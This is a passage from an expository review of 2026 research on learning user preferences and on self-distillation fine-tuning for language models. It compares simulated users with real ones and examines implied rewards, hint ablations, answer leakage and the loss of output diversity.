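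This experiment gives good reason to doubt that PROSE's gains would be as large with people, since PROSE's simulated users also came from GPT-4o and were told to exaggerate their preferences. It doesn't show that PROSE would fail with people, because it used edits, which PROSE avoids, and its methods lacked PROSE's redrafting and its check against other texts. The participants' tendency to cut sentences even supports the argument against learning from edits. The main analysis included only 30 of the 76 people recruited, after Gröner and Chiou excluded those who finished in under five minutes or left the first summary unchanged. Including those who left the summary unchanged led to the same conclusions.

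Newer models won't necessarily make better simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who worked through tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models didn't reliably produce more realistic users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found large differences between real users and 24 simulated ones in writing and coding.

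### Trials with real preferences

In a small trial of DITTO, sixteen participants each wrote four emails, with the option of starting from a GPT-4 draft. They then compared emails produced by different methods and chose the ones they preferred, without knowing which method had produced each. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of their comparisons. GPT-4's won 51.6% when its prompt contained the participant's emails, and 46.9% when participants wrote their own instructions. Many participants were doctoral students with experience of prompting, which suggests that even practised users find it hard to say what they want. The trial doesn't show that DITTO learned why participants wrote as they did. As a side effect of training on a few texts, some models began to answer programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code."

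Imitating real writers is still difficult. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), a language model wrote posts in the style of 50 bloggers, using examples, a description of the blogger's style, or examples contrasted with other people's posts. By an automatic measure of style, all of these imitations were less like the blogger's writing than other bloggers' posts were. The test covered only one model and didn't include PROSE's redrafting.

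Few researchers test such systems on the people they are meant for. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, found that only two of 31 papers on personalisation at a major 2025 conference included studies with real end users. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) still relies on simulated users with hidden preferences. Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that describes a scientist's knowledge, style and opinions from papers the scientist has picked, and interviewed 21 people who tried it. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its descriptions, suggestions and reports. But some descriptions presented something that applied to only some of the papers as true of the person in general. PROSE's check against other texts is meant to prevent this mistake. Language models used as judges predicted the participants'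 satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common rating.

Users can correct a description that the assistant shows them, but they may not know their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people choose which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards, the participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency didn't. Rules based on what people said predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 61.3% for rules based on what they had chosen. The difference is small, and the choices were about when to get help, not about style. Maya can probably confirm from her sent emails that she puts requests first, but her explanation of why would be harder to check.

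## Language models that learn by reading an expert's solution

PROSE produces a written description of a user's inferred preferences, which the user can check. Developers can also train a language model on an expert's solution without anyone stating why the expert chose it. Suppose the model usually solves 3(x + 1) = 15 by distributing the 3, but the expert divides by 3 first. Developers could train the model to repeat the expert's words, or they could base the training on how the model's own answers change after it reads the solution.

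### Imitation and self-distillation

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each of the expert's tokens from the ones before it. If the expert wrote "Divide both sides by 3", the model becomes more likely to write exactly that and less likely to write "Divide by 3 on both sides".

A model that learns by reading an expert's solution practises only on text it didn't write, so it gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Training on unfamiliar text can also damage the model's other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation fine-tuning as a way to reduce both problems.

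Their method uses two copies of the same model. The student copy sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher copy sees the problem, the expert's solution and an instruction to write its own answer. The training program works out how likely the teacher would have been to write each token of the student's answer, and moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher doesn't write an answer during training.

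The program measures the gap between the two copies with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the possible answers y, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the student distributes with probability 0.8 and divides with probability 0.2, while the teacher does each half the time, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. For a problem x and a demonstration c, the student's probabilities π_θ should make this as small as possible:

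KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)).

(In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the two distributions swapped, which gives 0.22 in the example.)

### The implied reward

Shenfeld and colleagues show that this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

r(y, x, c) = log π(y|x, c) − log π_k(y|x),

where π_k is the current student. An answer earns a positive reward if reading the demonstration makes it more likely, and a negative one if reading it makes it less likely. The method is thus a relative of inverse reinforcement learning, except that the model's own reaction to the demonstration supplies the reward.

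The derivation starts from the formula behind direct preference optimisation. In this formula, an answer's reward is, up to scale and a constant, the logarithm of its probability under the ideal new model minus the logarithm of its probability under the old one. Nobody knows the ideal probabilities, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the teacher's are close to them, which means assuming that the change caused by reading the demonstration reflects what the expert intended.

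Here are some invented probabilities for two complete answers to 3(x + 1) = 15, both correct:

| Answer | Probability before reading | Probability after reading | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributes, as the model usually does | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.61 |
| Divides first, as the expert did | 0.05 | 0.20 | +1.39 |

A reward for correctness would score these answers equally. The implied reward penalises the first, but the calculation doesn't show whether the difference mattered. The implied reward would be −1.61 whether the expert wanted fewer steps, the expert divided out of habit, or the model tends to repeat whatever it has just read.

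Averaged over the student's own answers, the implied reward equals minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it is never above zero. If a demonstration changes the teacher's probabilities at all, some of the student's answers will therefore be penalised, even if all of them are correct.

The reward can also be split into a part for each token. If the opening line "3x + 3 = 15" falls in probability from 0.5 to 0.1 and the rest of the answer is unaffected, that line accounts for the whole reward of −1.61. This helps to locate the disagreement, as lining up Mandy's and Erica's solutions did, but doesn't explain it.

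Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, worked out what such rewards do to two correct answers. In a simplified version where the teacher never changes, and β is the cost of straying from the original model,

new odds = old odds × exp((difference in implied reward)/(1 + β)).

Distributing starts out twice as likely as dividing. With β = 1, the new odds are 2 × exp(−3.00/2), or about 0.45, so distributing ends up less than half as likely as dividing. Training on correctness alone would ideally leave the odds at 2.

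The scores also depend on which correct solution the teacher reads. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, took 500 maths problems with two verified solutions each and swapped the solutions while keeping the student's text the same. In one example, only one of the teacher's five most likely next tokens was still in the top five after the swap. To reduce this effect, they make four copies of the solution, hide a random 30% of the tokens in each, and average the teacher's predictions. This brought the predictions from the two solutions closer together on 80% of the problems. It also raised the average competition score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 64.8% to 66.1%.

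That is an improvement if only right answers matter. But if the expert ordered the steps for a reason, making the teacher less sensitive to the order could also weaken what the student learns from it.

### A perfect score with the answer in view

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their assumption on a task where a model has to turn a user's request into the right software command. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% right on its own and 100% right after reading the relevant demonstration. The researchers read 50 of the explanations it gave after reading a demonstration and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher, which is the model given the demonstration, was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained to imitate the demonstrations.

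The 100% score is weak evidence of understanding, because the correct command was in the demonstration. A model that copied it and then made up a justification would also score 100%. The 50 explanations are evidence against blind copying, but a capable model can often construct a valid argument for an answer it already knows. The short distance suggests that the teacher wasn't reciting whole demonstrations, but the teacher could still have written its own reasoning and copied the last line.

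The task also leaves little room for an expert's preference. The demonstration corrected a mistake in the 58% of cases that the model got wrong by itself. In the other 42%, the model is more like the pupil who distributes correctly, and it would be useful to know how often the implied reward was negative in those cases.

A short proof in *PAST* (2026) shows that a student may learn nothing from a teacher whose own answers would always pass. Suppose a student has to write ten letters, each H or T, and passes if all ten are the same. A student who picks at random passes one time in 512. The teacher can see the student's finished attempt and recommends its last letter at every position. If the teacher wrote its own answer, it would repeat that letter ten times and always pass. But the student can't know its last letter in advance. Over many attempts, the teacher recommends H half the time at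 every position, which is how often the student already writes it, so training changes nothing.

A student can therefore learn only the part of the teacher's advice that it can predict from the problem and its own working so far. If an expert divides whenever doing so keeps the numbers whole, the student can predict from the equation when the expert will divide. It can just as easily predict the choices of an expert who always divides out of habit, so this training teaches habits as readily as principles.

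### How the students did without the demonstration

The student's results on new problems are better evidence than the teacher's. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on chemistry questions, software commands and medical questions, and self-distillation gave higher accuracy than imitation on all three. In chemistry, it led by 4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 7 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with imitation, and the researchers think it was too weak to make good use of the demonstrations.

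When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills under self-distillation but lost them under imitation as soon as training moved to the next skill. Imitation also did much more damage to unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and programming. Self-distillation needed about two and a half times as much computation as imitation and four times as much training time.

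To test generalisation, the researchers taught a model about natural disasters from 2025, which were too recent for it to know about. On direct questions, the self-distilled model got every detail right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for imitation. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, while imitation again scored 80%. The self-distilled model had evidently learned facts it could use in new ways. Part of the reason was that it practised on its own answers. On the software task, students did worse when they learned from a fixed set of answers written by the same teacher.

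In one experiment, self-distillation let the student learn from expert answers without closely copying their form. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers that included no reasoning. Imitation shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation shortened them by 9% and raised accuracy to 43.7%. The experts' brevity was incidental here. If they had kept their answers short on purpose, the self-distilled student would have largely missed that intention. The researchers acknowledge that their method struggles to change a model's general way of responding.

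### Full solutions, strategies and problem types

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced a very similar method for mathematics. It compares the method to a student reading a solution and retracing why it works, much like the pupils who explained worked examples to themselves. If the model learns this way, a full solution should teach it more than a vague hint.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, tested this on three sizes of Qwen3. They had another model condense each solution into a named strategy, a way of looking at the problem, or just the type of problem, none of which was supposed to include the answer. The table gives average scores on three maths competitions, using each model's best results during training:

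| What the teacher saw | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Way of looking at the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Problem type | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The differences between hints are small, and most come from a single training run. But when Tian and colleagues ran three of the conditions two more times, the hint giving only the problem type still did slightly better than the full solution at the two larger sizes. That hint averaged 18 tokens, compared with 657 for a full solution. It doesn't show the teacher which steps the expert took, so most of the improvement can't have come from learning the expert's particular choices.

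Much of the improvement in these experiments didn't need a hint. The teacher used the model's "thinking" mode, meant for long reasoning, while the student answered directly. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) used the same arrangement but gave some teachers no solution. Qwen3-1.7B still improved by 1.8 points. It improved by 1.7 points when the teacher saw the answer to a different problem, and by 3.1 when the teacher saw a polished solution to the right one. The extra 1.3 points might be chance, because the researchers compared many kinds of hint. A full record of the reasoning helped another model, SmolLM3-3B, more clearly, adding 2 points halfway through training.

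Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, removed the difference in modes by turning thinking off for both copies of the 4-billion-parameter model. They then gave some teachers a solution to a different problem and told them that it was neither a solution nor a hint. These are the averages over the same three competitions:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Student's score (%) |
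|---|---|
| (No training) | 18.7 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| The final answer | 15.3 |
| The solution to that problem | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 26.1 |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5 |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

A solution to a different problem worked at least as well as the matching solution. The gap was much larger with the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 41.4% with the unrelated solution and 31.1% with the matching one. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may not mean much. But a solution to an unrelated problem can't show why an expert chose a particular method for this one. So in mathematics, much of the change that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to the expert's intent seems to come from the model learning, more generally,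 to write a proper worked solution.

This objection is weaker for the natural disasters, because a model could not learn what happened in 2025 from a general shift in style. There, the student reached 89% accuracy when its teacher saw both the article and the answer, compared with 75% when the teacher saw only the article.

### Separating a strategy from a leaked answer

A teacher given the answer can push the student towards it without conveying any method. To measure this, *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) compares four kinds of extra information for the teacher. Students scored 18.98 when the teacher had only the final answer, 20.83 when it had a reference solution, 27.50 when it had a correct solution written by the student model itself, and 25.83 when it had that solution with the final answer deleted. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reasoning, although the answer may still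 have appeared in the working.

The model also learned more from its own correct solution than from the reference. This suggests that self-distillation works best when the demonstration resembles something the model might have written, which is a problem when the goal is to teach it an unfamiliar method.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether their hints leaked the answer. About 1.4% of the named strategies contained something equivalent to the answer, but fewer than 0.1% of the problem types did, so leaks can't explain why the problem types worked so well.

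Other leaks show up in what the students write. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students that saw only a question sometimes referred to "the given solution". Shenfeld and colleagues noticed phrases like "Based on the text..." and suppressed them by excluding the first few tokens of each answer from training. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which compares 16 kinds of extra information, warns that leaked information can change the teacher's performance without helping the student, so the teacher's score is a poor guide for choosing what to show the teacher.

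All these tests count right answers, so they can't detect a preference between correct methods. To test for one, a researcher could write two sets of demonstrations for the same equations. The expert would always divide first in one set, but in the other would divide first only when the numbers stay whole, and otherwise distribute. The researcher would train one copy of a model on each set, then have both copies solve 3(x + 1) = 18 and 3(x + 1) = 16 without help. If the copies used different methods on the second equation, the difference must have come from the expert's working, because the final answers were the same in both sets.

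### Solutions from stronger models

Developers often want a small model to learn from a much stronger one, but the stronger model's solutions may be hard to imitate, and some companies hide their models' reasoning. In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used solutions from three stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which returned only short final responses. When they trained the smallest student model to imitate Luna's responses, its competition score fell from 10.8% to 2.8%. The score rose to 12.5% when they instead showed the responses to a copy of the student that acted as its teacher. Across 12 pairings of student and stronger model, their method always improved on the untrained student, by 1.2 to 4.7 points.

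Their method also avoids penalising correct solutions. A program checks the student's final answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole solution more likely, regardless of the teacher's probabilities. If the answer is wrong, training makes the solution less likely, and the teacher's probabilities only affect how the penalty is divided among the tokens. The solution that distributes would no longer get −1.61, because its final answer, x = 4, is correct.

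This protects the learner's own solution but prevents the learner from using any information in how the expert's differs. It treats all correct answers the same, whether or not they resemble the expert's, so a model that always distributes correctly would never learn that the expert prefers to divide. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, by contrast, responds to every difference, including those that don't matter.

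### When the method makes models worse

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation can also weaken models that reason at length, particularly when the teacher sees a full solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, cites losses of up to 17% of the original score, although the same information helped models trained to follow instructions.

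Zhang and colleagues reproduced the problem by changing only how the student answered during training. The same solutions helped the student when it answered directly but harmed it when it reasoned at length. In both conditions, the teacher made words like "wait" and "check" less likely, and relaxing the training on those words barely changed how often the student used them. These findings count against one proposed explanation, that a teacher given the answer assigns low probability to such words and so trains the student not to reconsider.

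The teacher may also provide poor guidance on attempts unlike the demonstration. In *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), teachers predicted 78% and 80% of the reference's next tokens on two tasks when following the reference text, but only 3% and 6.5% when following students' attempts. These figures overstate the problem because the measure requires the reference's token at exactly the same position, so a correct attempt with one extra word at the start would fail at almost every position. But hardly any of these attempts matched the reference answer, so the teachers may still have provided little useful guidance on them.

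Less common solutions can disappear as well. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used a version of the method in which the teacher reads one of the student's own correct answers. Common answers are more likely to become demonstrations, and the teacher then favours answers like them. On science questions, the researchers compared this with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness:

| Model and training | One attempt correct (%) | At least one of 16 correct (%) |
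|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correctness reward | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, correctness reward | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

The self-distilled models were right more often on the first attempt but gained less from further attempts, which suggests that they kept trying the same approach. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their self-distilled models stayed ahead even with 128 attempts. However, they compared self-distillation with imitation and the untrained model, not with a correctness reward, so both results can be true.

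Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained models to find paths through a network in which several routes were valid but some were shorter. The self-distilled models learned the easy routes but failed on harder networks that required them to have explored the others. Supplying correct demonstrations from outside didn't solve the problem. The trained models still used only a narrow range of routes, no matter how varied the demonstrations were.
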